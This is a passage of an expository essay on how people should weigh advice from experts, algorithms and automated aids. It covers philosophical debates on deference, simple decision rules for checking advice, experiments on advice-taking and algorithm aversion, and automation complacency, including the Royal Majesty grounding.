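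Jäger's more important doubt is whether authorities have considered everything a layperson knows. He retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot had to plan a long flight. After careful calculations, Bocheński chose an altitude of 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the journey by heart, called this nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor left. Bocheński followed the instructions without learning whether the instructor had considered the reasons behind his original plan.

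You can use a long record of the adviser's advice and your own opinions to test whether your opinion adds anything. Your opinion is worth considering if the adviser is right clearly more often when you agree than when you disagree, and redundant if the adviser is right about equally often either way. It is usually quicker to tell the adviser what you know and ask whether it changes the advice. A patient who mentions an allergy and then follows the doctor's revised prescription benefits from both the new information and the doctor's skill at using it.

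Sometimes you and the adviser have the same evidence, but you aren't certain who is better at judging it. A weighted average is then a reasonable rule:

new probability = *q* × adviser's probability + (1 − *q*) × your probability,

where *q* is your confidence that the adviser is the better judge. If the adviser says 90%, you would have said 30%, and *q* is 95%, the result is 87%. So you defer completely only if you are certain that the adviser is better, but with most experts you come close. The average always lies between the two opinions, which makes it the wrong rule for independent evidence. There, as the earlier example shows, a 90% reliable adviser and a 70% reliable person who agree should be 95% confident.

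### Bad authorities, lost reasons and lost understanding

The calculations so far assume that you have chosen a good adviser. Many objections to preemption concern people who haven't, or who need more from an adviser than the right answer.

In a standard example, a doctor you trust tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour. Zagzebski answers that you can reject the advice, because you are more confident that nobody should take so many pills than that the doctor is a good guide to your health. Lackey replies that this leaves two problems. First, if the doctor's word has replaced all your own reasons, it is unclear what would make the advice seem outrageous to you. Second, some outrageous claims seem normal to people in certain communities. Her example is a churchgoer whose pastor teaches that women are morally inferior to men. Zagzebski's view makes it rational for the churchgoer to believe this,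 as long as they conscientiously regard the pastor as a moral authority.

A fairly good answer to the first problem is to keep using what you know about pills to judge the doctor, even if you don't use it to second-guess an ordinary prescription. If the doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, a slip of the pen is far more likely than a medicine that requires that dose. Thomas Grundmann argues in *Preemptive Authority* that laypeople should not reject an expert's judgement just because it seems outrageous, since some outrageous judgements are true. According to Jäger, Grundmann suggests looking for other grounds, such as disagreement from other authorities, logical mistakes, or consequences that another discipline has shown to be false.

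The second problem is harder, and it isn't clear that Lackey's view solves it. She holds that experts should always be treated as advisers whose word is weighed with other evidence, which makes a belief only as rational as the evidence for it. But careful weighing won't help someone who got nearly all their evidence from an insular community. One advantage of the total evidence view here is that contrary evidence can count as soon as it arrives, whereas Lackey argues that preemption would screen it off along with everything else.

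She also points out that someone who has relied on one authority for years has had no reason to look for other evidence or hear opposing views, and may have nothing to fall back on if they later reject that authority. Advisers can also depend on a single source. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, entirely on the word of a competent colleague who had no time to explain the test results. The diagnosis is right, but the oncologist can't answer the patient's questions. Lackey thinks an expert should be able to. She also thinks clear explanations and careful listening help laypeople identify good advisers, though a quack can offer both.

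Jäger's own objection is that preemption neglects understanding, which involves seeing how the reasons for and against a claim fit together. Good teachers want pupils to see which of their reasons were good and where they went wrong, rather than discard their reasons and copy the answer. He calls someone who helps in this way a Socratic authority, even if they don't know the answer.

How much an adviser's explanation matters depends on whether you want to act on the advice or learn from it. A patient who needs treatment tonight can do without an explanation, but a medical student needs one. You can usually do both by following the advice now and asking for the reasons later.

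### Advisers who doubt themselves

Good advisers often admit that someone else may be a better judge. It seems reasonable to defer to such people anyway, but a standard definition of deference, a principle called Reflection, makes this impossible. Reflection requires you to adopt an expert's probabilities once you suppose that they are the expert's. Imagine that either Ann or Ben is the expert, and Ann is only 70% sure that she is. If you suppose that Ann is the expert, you have to be certain, under that supposition, that she is. But Reflection also requires you to adopt all her opinions, so you would have to be only 70% sure of it too.

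Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, define deference in terms of decisions instead. You defer to an expert if, whatever the decision, you would rather make it using the expert's probabilities than your own. They compare this to giving the expert power of attorney, though you still weigh the gains and losses yourself.

In one of their examples, you give each of two possibilities 50%. The expert gives the first 90% if it is true, and gives the second 80% if that one is true. The expert is modest, because the remaining doubt includes doubt about which opinion an expert should hold. You wouldn't copy the 90%, because once you heard it you could infer that the first possibility was true. But you would let the expert bet for you, since the expert would always bet on the true possibility and you would be guessing.

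Nobody should defer to an expert who always gives the true possibility only 20%, because that expert would always bet on the wrong one. However, a popular repair of Reflection allows such deference. Under the repaired principle, you should adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that they are the expert, but there are almost no limits on the opinions the expert actually has.

Dorst and colleagues prove that their definition is equivalent to a principle they call Total Trust. For any quantity *X* and any number *t*,

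your estimate of *X*, given that the expert's estimate is at least *t*, is at least *t*.

If you totally trust an expert and learn that they put the chance of rain at 70% or more, your own figure should be 70% or more. One can prove that you totally trust an expert's estimates exactly when you expect them to be at least as accurate as yours by every reasonable measure, meaning every measure that, like the Brier score, rewards people for stating what they really believe. The Brier score alone isn't enough, because you can expect someone to have a better Brier score than yours without totally trusting them.

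Total Trust can be limited to a single topic, such as the weather. It then doesn't require you to copy the adviser's numbers, even if the adviser has no self-doubt.

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on half of all days and a 20% chance on the rest, and it actually rains on 90% and 10% of those days. If you would otherwise say 50% every day, you should prefer to decide by her forecasts, whatever the decision. You would do even better by correcting them to 90% and 10%. Now suppose she says 90% and 10%, but it rains on 80% and 20% of those days. Her forecasts are still much more informative than yours, but you can't rely on them for every decision. If something is worth doing only when the chance of rain is above 85%, her forecasts would lead you to do it on days when the chance is only 80%. If you follow forecasts without correcting them, a forecaster who is too cautious is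 safer than one who is too sure.

The definition also removes some of the conflict between preemption and the total evidence view. You can defer in this sense, preferring the adviser's probabilities to the ones you started with, and still adjust them for what you know once you have heard them.

### Lange on deferring to AI

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies the debate to AI systems that are much more reliable than their users in some domain. He thinks the case for preemption looks especially strong here, because such a system may be very accurate and doesn't get tired. But he argues that the usual objections become stronger too.

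A system's good average record may lead people to assume that it has already considered their reasons when it hasn't. If AI also selects what people read and see, they may find it hard to notice that it is misleading them. And many systems give a result without reasons, so a doctor who drops their own reasoning in favour of an AI diagnosis may have no reasons left to support the diagnosis. Lange bases these worries on how the systems work, not on experiments with users. The last worry applies better to a program that classifies scans than to a chatbot, which will explain its answer if asked, although the explanation may not show how it reached the answer.

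His alternative is a total evidence view with deference as the default. You defer to a system that has shown itself to be reliable, but you withhold or reconsider your deference if any of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
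- You have independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

The third condition covers the only case so far in which the less reliable judge should choose the answer, and the earlier figures show why. If two independent advisers are each 90% reliable and they disagree, their opinions cancel out. Your own opinion then decides the matter, and you will be right 70% of the time.

The fourth condition could do harm if people took it as permission to follow their own judgment whenever they disagree with the system. Someone who is independently right 70% of the time has reasons of their own in all 34 disagreements. If they withheld deference and used their own answer each time, they would get 70 right instead of 90. "Reconsider" is therefore usually the better response. Lange suggests giving the system the missing information and asking for a new assessment, or weighing your reasons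 against its conclusion. Asking for a new assessment works only if the system responds to the information itself. If it tends to change its answer whenever a user objects, its second answer is less reliable than its first.

Lange also thinks that specialists who look for these conditions are less likely to lose their skills, and that their ability to catch errors is a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral arguments about responsibility. He adds that distrust is justified when a system hasn't proved reliable. By his standards, few systems in use when he wrote would qualify for default deference. He thinks some narrow medical imaging tools come close, if they have been through rigorous clinical testing and doctors have a way to question odd results.

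### When a check is worth its price

Following and weighing both leave you with some chance of error. If you can pay to find out whether the advice is right, the rule is to check when

(1 − reliability) × loss from an error > cost of the check.

Suppose that acting on wrong advice would cost you 500 and a perfect check costs 20. The check is worth buying if the chance of error is above 20 / 500, or 4%, which means the adviser is less than 96% reliable. With a 90% reliable adviser, you would expect to lose 50 per question without checking, so the check saves you 30 on average after its cost. This assumes that the result could still change what you do; otherwise, the check is worth nothing.

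Your own opinion also helps you decide which of the adviser's answers to check. In the example where the adviser is right 90% of the time and you are right 70% of the time, a check is worth up to 103 when you disagree and up to 23 when you agree. The table gives the average cost per question, including checks and errors.

| Policy | Check costs 20 | Check costs 30 | Check costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
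| Never check | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Check everything | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Check only when you disagree | 21.8 | 25.2 | 35.4 |

When checks are cheap, checking everything is best. If each check costs 60, checking everything costs more than never checking, but checking only the disagreements still cuts the total cost by nearly a third. That method requires you to form your opinion before you see the advice, because once you have adjusted your opinion to match, you can't use disagreement to decide which answers to check.

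Real checks also miss some errors. If a check catches 80% of errors, it prevents only 80% of the expected loss, and the cut-off falls from 96% to 95%. If it also rejects 5% of right answers, and each wrong rejection costs 100, the cut-off falls to about 94%.

A second opinion may be worth less than people expect. Suppose there are two possible answers, you have to choose one, and a second independent adviser is also 90% reliable. If the advisers agree, you keep the first answer. If they disagree, you break the tie with your own judgement, which is right 70% of the time. This raises your accuracy from 90% to 93.6%. If a mistake costs 500, that saves 18 on average, which is less than the 20 you paid for the second opinion. If you instead pay another 20 for a third adviser whenever the first two disagree, your accuracy rises to 97.2%, which saves 36 for an average price of 23.6. So a second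 opinion may be worth buying only if you are prepared to buy a third, or if you can decline to act when the first two disagree.

Under the rule, a check's value is only what it saves on the question at hand. With a 98% reliable adviser, a check that costs 20 saves only 10 on average, so you would never check. But then you might not notice if the adviser became less reliable. Checking one answer in 20, chosen at random, would cost you a net 0.5 per question and give you a record for testing the adviser's reliability.

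## How people revise their trust in human advisers and algorithms

Psychologists usually study advice with an experiment called the judge-adviser system. You answer a question, see an adviser's answer, and then give a final answer, which may differ from your first. If the answers are numbers, the experimenter can calculate how much weight you gave the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

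The weight given to advice is 0 if you ignore it and 1 if you adopt it completely. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, gives the example of someone who thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and whose adviser says 1830. If this person's final answer were 1885, they would have moved 20 of the 75 years towards the advice, a weight of 0.27.

That was the average weight in Yaniv's first study, in which 30 students estimated the dates of 15 historical events. The advice came from a pool of 50 answers that other students had given earlier, and participants earned a bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average. The advisers should have been about as accurate as the participants, but 28 of the 30 participants gave the advice an average weight below 0.5. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. The canal opened in 1869, so in that example averaging the two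 estimates would have given almost exactly the right date. Averaging is seldom that accurate, but two people's errors often fall on opposite sides of the truth and partly cancel.

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) reported four studies of how people use advice. Three measured how much weight people gave the advice, and the fourth measured how much they would pay for it. People discounted both good and poor advice, though better advisers had more influence. They quickly formed opinions of their advisers, and a good reputation was easier to lose than to gain.

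Later experiments have found the same tendency in a milder form. Across 129 datasets, with 17,296 participants in total, the average weight of advice was 0.39. The true figure may be lower, because studies in which people made little use of advice appear to have been less likely to be published.

### What discounting costs

Suppose your errors are independent of the adviser's and neither of you tends to guess too high or too low. Let *E* be your typical error (the square root of your average squared error) and *A* the adviser's. The most accurate combination then gives the advice a weight of

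*E*² / (*E*² + *A*²).

If you and your adviser are equally accurate, this is 0.5. The table shows your typical error after you take the advice, assuming it was 100 before.

| Adviser's typical error | Weight 0.27 | Weight 0.39 | Weight 0.5 | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 45 (at 0.8) |
| 100 | 78 | 72 | 71 | 71 (at 0.5) |
| 200 | 91 | 99 | 112 | 89 (at 0.2) |

When an adviser is as good as you, giving their advice a weight of 0.39 works almost as well as 0.5. Discounting makes your estimates much less accurate when the adviser is much better than you, but it limits your error when the adviser is much worse. If you were equally likely to have any of these three advisers and couldn't tell which, the best single weight would be 0.36. So moderate discounting can be sensible when you know little about an adviser.

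This doesn't excuse the students in Yaniv's study. They knew their advisers were other students, so as a group they would have done best by giving the advice about half the weight. The more knowledgeable participants discounted advice more, which is reasonable, but 28 out of 30 can't all have been much better than the typical student.

The average weight can also hide a worse mistake. In more than 100,000 answers from 49 experiments, people often chose either their own estimate or the adviser's instead of a value in between. If you kept your own answer 61% of the time and adopted an equally good adviser's answer the other 39%, your average weight on the advice would be 0.39, but your typical error would still be 100 because none of the errors would cancel.

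### Why people favour their own opinions

*Context of advice*, a chapter of Matt Jaquiery's thesis, reviews explanations for why people give advice too little weight. One is that they overestimate their own ability. That probably plays a part, but people gave advice too little weight even by their own assessment of how good the adviser was. Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. However, when researchers secretly swapped the two estimates, participants favoured the adviser's estimate, which they believed was their own, even though they couldn't have had better reasons for an estimate they had never made.

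People seem to judge opinions more fairly when none of them is their own. *Decision-making for a social world* describes an experiment in which people who combined others' estimates without first forming their own were more accurate than people who already had an opinion. But anyone who uses disagreement to decide which advice to check has to form an opinion first. One solution is to write down your estimate before you see the advice, then combine the two as if both came from strangers.

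Jaquiery argues that discounting advice can be rational. Outside the laboratory, advisers may have reasons to mislead you or may put less effort into your problem than you do. You may also misunderstand what they tell you. These dangers don't apply to your own opinion, so a general habit of giving advice less weight could serve you well, even if it costs you money in an experiment with an honest adviser.

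Another chapter, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, tests whether people discount advice more when the adviser might mislead them. Participants estimated dates with help from two computerised advisers that produced advice in the same way. The instructions said that the first would give the best advice it could and that the second might sometimes try to mislead. Participants rated the honesty of each piece of advice before giving a final answer. Even when they rated advice as honest, they gave it less weight if it came from the second adviser (0.48) than if it came from the first (0.67).

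Only 15 people contributed to that comparison, but the difference is in the direction Jaquiery predicted. The difference is also reasonable, because someone who suspects an adviser will sometimes fail to spot a lie. But participants still gave the honest adviser too little weight. The advisers' estimates were off by about eight years on average and the participants' first estimates by about 19, so by the formula above, the best weight would have been roughly 0.85.

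General wariness explains some other findings less well. In one experiment that Jaquiery describes, people gave some weight to estimates they knew came from a random number generator, about as much as they gave to people without special expertise. A wary person should have ignored the random numbers. People also give several advisers about the same total weight as one. If you have eight independent advisers, each as good as you, your own opinion deserves only a ninth of the weight. Distrust of each adviser could justify giving it somewhat more, but can't explain why the number of advisers makes so little difference.

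### Losing a reputation faster than gaining one

Yaniv and Kleinberger found that reputations are easier to lose than to gain. Part of this asymmetry follows from Bayes' rule and so isn't a bias. When you think an adviser is reliable, one failure should change your opinion more than one success, as in the example of the failed treatment.

The same rule reverses the asymmetry for advisers you expect to be poor. Suppose you think an adviser is right either 20% or 50% of the time. A success multiplies the odds on the higher figure by 2.5, while a failure divides them by only 1.6. If the possible figures are 30% and 70%, successes and failures count equally. So finding that people lower their trust faster than they raise it isn't enough to show that they overreact to failures. An experiment has to compare their revisions with the ones that Bayes' rule requires for that adviser.

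There are still reasons to suspect a bias. Yaniv and Kleinberger connect their finding to the negativity effect, a tendency to give bad information about people more weight than good. If that tendency is general, it won't reverse for a poor adviser as it should. People also seem to treat an unknown adviser almost like a poor one. Across 129 samples, the average weight of advice was 0.48 when participants had reason to think the adviser was good, 0.37 when they had no particular information, and 0.32 when they had reason to think the adviser was poor.

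People also act on past results that can't help them predict future ones. In one experiment, the advisers' quality in one round was unrelated to their quality in the next. Participants still tended to repeat what they had done after a correct guess and change it after a wrong one, although this couldn't improve their accuracy.

Even people who revise their trust correctly can end up trusting an adviser too little, because they stop getting evidence about the adviser once they stop asking for advice. If they stop after a failure, they won't see the later successes that would have restored their trust. People who trust an adviser too much keep asking for advice, which gives them more chances to discover the mistake. Someone who drops every adviser at the first failure will keep one who is right 90% of the time for only ten cases on average.

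### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Often people never find out whether the advice they received was right. They may then judge the adviser by how often the two of them agree, which sounds circular but can work. If a question has two possible answers, you are right with probability *a*, the adviser is right with probability *b*, and your errors are independent, then

chance that you agree = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

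If you are right 70% of the time, you will agree with an 80% reliable adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60% reliable one on 54%. Agreement is therefore a weak sign of accuracy, and you would need to ask each adviser nearly 300 questions to clearly distinguish that gap from chance. If you are right only half the time, you will agree with both advisers equally often, so agreement won't help you judge which is more reliable.

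*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) suggests that people judge advisers more accurately by considering how sure they were of their own answers. If you were almost certain and the adviser disagreed, the adviser was probably wrong, but you learn very little from a disagreement when you were guessing. You can even learn that an adviser is better than you are, because a good adviser will agree with you mostly on the questions where you felt sure.

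In one experiment, 46 people saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which contained more. They then heard the opinion of one of four computerised advisers, two of which were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers. The more accurate advisers had more influence in both groups, so people could tell good advice from bad without being told whether each answer was right.

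The advisers' errors in that experiment were independent of the participants' errors. In a second experiment, also with 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung made some advisers likely to repeat participants' mistakes. The figures for two of the four advisers show why this matters. They are calculated for someone who is right 70% of the time on their own, about the accuracy the experimenters set the task to produce.

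| | Accurate but often disagrees | Less accurate but often agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser is right | 80% | 60% |
| Adviser agrees with you | 60% | 80% |
| You are right, if the adviser agrees | 92% | 69% |
| You are right, if the adviser disagrees | 38% | 75% |

You can be much more confident when the first adviser agrees with you, and you should usually change your answer when they disagree. The second adviser is nearly useless. Their agreement should make you very slightly less confident, because they agree with you a little more often when you are wrong than when you are right.

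Participants who got no feedback gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, and their ratings showed no sign of depending on accuracy. Accurate advisers did influence their answers more, but agreement had a larger effect. When participants got feedback, their ratings depended mainly on accuracy, though they still gave advisers some credit for agreement.

*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments, with 360 people in total, on whether people prefer to consult advisers who agree with them. Participants first got to know two advisers, then chose which one to ask on each question. When the advisers differed mainly in how often they agreed with the participant, their advice was equally or almost equally accurate. Without feedback, participants chose the more agreeable adviser 61% of the time in a dot task and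 63% of the time on questions about historical dates. With feedback, the figure for the date questions was 52%, but individual preferences varied so much that the drop from 63% could be due to chance.

People can come to trust an adviser without any evidence of accuracy, even one who simply repeats their opinions. But they don't always put agreement first. Jaquiery and Yeung had participants choose between an accurate adviser and an agreeable one. Without feedback, the choices split about evenly, with some people always choosing the accurate adviser and some always choosing the agreeable one, though the researchers had expected participants to prefer the agreeable one. When participants had received feedback, they chose the accurate adviser 83% of the time.

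Even occasional feedback can be useful if it covers cases on which you and an adviser disagreed. Cases where you agreed don't show which of you is the better judge, so if you can look up only a few answers, it is best to include some disagreements.

### Algorithms that make mistakes

People often seem less forgiving when the adviser is an algorithm. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to predict real outcomes, such as how well MBA students would do or how many airline passengers would depart from each US state. Across five studies, participants first saw forecasts by an algorithm, a human, both or neither, and then chose which forecaster's future predictions would determine their bonus.

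In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had seen an algorithm make forecasts had less confidence in it than those who had not, and were less likely to choose it over a human who forecast less accurately. This was true even of participants who had seen the algorithm do better than the human. The researchers explain that people lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake.

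Losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human isn't always unreasonable, since a mistake counts for more against an adviser expected to be nearly perfect. But finding that the algorithm is less accurate than expected doesn't make the human more accurate. People who have seen both forecasters answer the same questions should compare their records, and if the algorithm did better, they have no obvious reason to choose the human.

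One reason people prefer human advice to an algorithm's may be that they expect only the human to improve. In seven studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume that algorithms can't learn from their mistakes. They suggest that people may avoid it less when shown that an algorithm can learn. The assumption is often false, though it is true of a fixed formula. Even then, the formula's inability to learn is a reason to choose the human only if the human is likely to improve enough to outperform it.

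In other experiments, people avoided algorithms more after blatant mistakes than after equally large mistakes that were harder to spot. They reacted similarly when a person made a blatant mistake, so some of what looks like a particular dislike of algorithms may be a dislike of obvious mistakes. This reaction is fairly sensible with people, because competent people seldom make such mistakes. It is a less reliable guide to algorithms, which can get an easy case badly wrong and still be more accurate than a human overall.

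### When people prefer the algorithm

In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported what looked like the opposite result, which they called algorithm appreciation. In judge-adviser experiments, people often gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person.

The two findings are compatible. Logg, Minson and Moore's participants hadn't watched the algorithm make mistakes, while the aversion in the 2015 studies appeared after people had seen an algorithm perform. People may start with a high opinion of algorithms and then lower it too far when the algorithms turn out to be imperfect. The experiments also measured different kinds of reliance. Someone may be happy to move an estimate towards an algorithm's advice but unwilling to let their whole bonus depend on the algorithm.

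How people respond to an algorithm also depends on which human it is compared with. Jaquiery's review describes a study in which people forecasting share prices gave the same advice less weight when it was labelled as coming from a statistical model rather than an expert human forecaster. They might have reacted differently if the human had been an ordinary member of the public.

Two large reviews from 2025 support the view that people have no fixed attitude to algorithms. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) reports an analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI only if they thought it was more capable than a human at the task and thought the task didn't require attention to them as individuals. Otherwise they preferred the human. For example, people readily use AI to forecast share prices, but patients often want a human doctor to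 look for skin cancer even when the AI is more accurate.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades of research on how consumers respond to AI. On average, consumers were slightly averse to AI, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. If you compared one randomly chosen person's response to AI with another's response to a human, the response to the human would be more favourable about 56% of the time. The size of the aversion depended on the subject and on how researchers labelled the AI. Zehnle and colleagues also argue that consumers' attitudes are changing rapidly, and that their resistance often results from how researchers study it.

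Results also depended on the method of measurement in the other review, where people favoured AI more in studies of their attitudes than in studies of their behaviour. A survey that finds people like AI may therefore overstate how much they will rely on it.

Wanting individual attention can be a good reason to prefer a human adviser, if the human learns relevant information that the algorithm doesn't have. But feeling that your case is unusual isn't evidence that a human will judge it better. A fairer test is whether human advisers who know such details are more accurate than the algorithm on cases like yours.

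## Working with automated aids: too much reliance and too little

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground about ten miles east of Nantucket Island, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody died, but the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) put the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

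Less than an hour after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna had come loose. Without a signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading but not drift. Nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect the switch, so it stopped correcting for wind and current, which pushed the ship off course for at least a day.

The crew had several chances to notice that the ship was off course. According to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, the radar showed a mark where the officers expected the first buoy on the route into Boston, but no one identified it as the ship passed. Lookouts later reported red lights, then white and blue water dead ahead, but the watch took no action. The master set the radar to a longer range and saw the coast of Nantucket only after the ship had run aground.

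Operators at some paper mills made the opposite mistake. They rejected new automatic controllers, and the mills lost some of the benefit. Lee and See take this case from fieldwork by Shoshana Zuboff, who also quotes a plant operator on judging a boiler by its sound, its smell and the colour of the fire. The operator felt uncomfortable working away from these signs, which was partly reasonable because computerisation had removed an independent way of checking the machine. The Royal Majesty's officers, by contrast, still had independent checks but hardly used them.

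In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave these mistakes the names engineers still use. Misuse is overreliance on automation, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. The terms usually describe how someone works with a machine over time, not single decisions. Parasuraman and Riley also described automation abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without considering how well people will do the work left to them. An autopilot that can't distinguish a satellite position from an estimate is arguably an example.

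### What people infer from an aid

Lee and See argue that people base their trust in an aid on three kinds of information. Performance is what the aid does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether someone is using it as they intended.

Suppose a plant installs an automatic controller for a pump. An operator may trust it because it has kept the flow steady for a month, because its way of reading the flow sensor makes sense, or because they have read in the manual that the maker designed it for this kind of pump. People also infer one of these reasons from another. For example, an operator may conclude from a month of steady flow that the controller's method is sound, or expect the flow to stay steady because the method seems sound.

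An aid's good record is little guide to how it will perform in conditions that haven't occurred yet, and this is where knowing how it works helps most. A ship's receiver may have been accurate on every previous voyage, but someone who knows that it falls back on dead reckoning when it loses the signal also knows that its record no longer applies then, and so knows to monitor the signal.

In an experiment that Lee and See describe, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with faith in it and judged its predictability only later. Researchers had expected trust in machines to develop in the opposite order, as it does between people, starting with observed reliability and ending in something like faith. It makes sense that the operators started with faith, because a new machine often comes with a manual but no record of past performance.

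Knowing how an aid fails can matter more than knowing how large its errors are. Small faults with unpredictable effects reduced operators' trust more than a large but constant error did. If a gauge always reads ten degrees too high, you can subtract ten, but you can't correct a gauge that is off by three degrees in an unknown direction. For the same reason, people will keep using a faulty machine if they already know about the fault.

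Explaining why an automated aid makes mistakes can restore trust in it, though that trust isn't always warranted. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with help from an automated detector. The students trusted the detector at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers explained why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

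The students seem to have treated the explanation as a general excuse for errors. It would have been better to use it to work out when errors were likely. If a detector mistakes shadows for people, a user should trust it less only in pictures full of shadows.

### How reliance decides what you see next

Whether someone relies on an aid depends on their trust in it and, according to Lee and See, on their workload, the perceived risk, the effort of switching the aid on and their confidence in their own skill. What they do then determines what they observe next, and those observations change their trust.

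People who distrust an aid can get caught in the same loop as people who stop consulting a human adviser. Suppose a controller succeeds on six of its first ten runs, and you succeed 80% of the time by hand. The formula for short records gives the controller a reliability of 58%, so you switch it off. The manufacturer then improves it until it works 95% of the time, but your estimate stays at 58% while it is off. If you tried it again and counted the old runs equally with the new ones, you would need 14 successes in a row before your estimate passed 80%. If you knew about the improvement and started a new record, you would need only four.

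Whether people can learn how reliable an aid is without using it depends on the type of aid. You can ignore a system that highlights possible targets on a screen and still see whether it was right, but you can judge a pump controller only while it is running the pump. The way to learn about such a controller is to try it when mistakes would do little harm. Lee and See note that some operators do this, knowingly accepting worse results for a while to learn how the automation behaves.

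The best-known experiments on the loop are by John Lee, the first author of that review, and Neville Moray. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant in which they could control pumps by hand or leave them to automatic controllers, and they rated their trust as faults occurred. Trust fell over time after a fault and recovered over time once the fault ended. Each fault had its largest effect immediately, and the remaining effect faded gradually. An equation that allowed for these lingering effects accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much participants relied on the automation.

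Operators' trust also did not recover fully when the controller became reliable again. Lee and See suggest this may be partly because operators who had switched to manual control could no longer watch the controller work. But a fault in one controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar, independent controllers.

Lee and Moray's second finding, published in 1994, was that trust alone didn't predict whether operators would use automation. They generally used it when they trusted it more than themselves, and took manual control when they didn't. This is close to the right rule, but it works only if people judge both the automation and themselves accurately. In one study that Lee and See cite, participants had more confidence in themselves than in an automated aid that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

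Self-confidence also affects how people respond to errors. When a car's navigation aid made mistakes, drivers' trust and reliance fell further in a city they knew than in one they didn't. It is reasonable to rely on the aid less in a familiar city, because drivers who know the streets need it less. The larger drop in trust is harder to defend, unless drivers could recognise more of the mistakes there.

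Because of the loop, small initial differences in trust can grow. An operator with slightly more trust may switch the automation on and come to trust it more, while one with slightly less stays with manual control and never learns how well the automation works. This could explain why some operators in these experiments settled on fully automatic control and others on fully manual.

Later work supports the finding that trust lost early is slow to return, but the trap may not be the whole explanation. In experiments reported in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), participants classified vessels with an aid that was right 55% of the time in some periods and 95% in others. They increased their use of the aid slowly when it started poor and improved, and cut back by a larger amount when it started good and got worse. They saw the aid's recommendations whether or not they accepted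 them, so they had plenty of chances to observe it.

### Missing the failures of a steady aid

The loop can also lead people to trust an aid too much. Those who trust it watch it less, so they may miss its occasional faults, and their trust keeps growing. This appears to be part of what psychologists call complacency.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) tested this with 24 adults on a simple flight simulator. Participants steered by joystick and managed the fuel themselves, while automation monitored four gauges. The automation was supposed to detect and correct 16 malfunctions every ten minutes, four per gauge. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice the malfunction. The researchers had warned all participants that the automation was not completely reliable.

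For half the participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant, at either 14 or nine of the 16 malfunctions caught in every ten minutes. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels. Over two hours, the second group became much better at catching the malfunctions the automation missed, and after the first 40 minutes they caught more than 80% of them. The first group's detection rate stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the first group improved but still didn't catch up.

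People using steady automation were no better at catching the malfunctions it missed when it missed seven in ten minutes than when it missed two. The automation's consistency seemed to make them inattentive more than how many malfunctions it missed. A better aid still leaves fewer malfunctions uncorrected. If you catch half of what the automation misses, one malfunction goes uncorrected every ten minutes with the better version, and three or four with the worse one.

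*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), a longer report of this work, describes two experiments with 40 people. The gap between automation with steady reliability and automation with varying reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied, so having other work to do was essential to the problem. The result also held in later experiments with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent faults.

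Moray objected that watching a reliable machine less can be optimal. By the rule for when to check, constant monitoring isn't worthwhile if failures are rare and your attention is valuable elsewhere, and even someone who monitors as often as they should will sometimes miss a failure. The objection is stronger for real cockpits than for the laboratory. For some participants, the automation missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes, so failures were not rare. The participants who caught more of them did not do detectably worse at steering or managing the fuel, so the others don't appear to have gained anything by watching less closely.

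A general tendency to trust machines doesn't explain the misses either. In another experiment where the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7%. Lee and See compare this to the finding that trusting people are often better judges of whom to trust, though they say the idea needs more research.

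### How reliable an aid has to be

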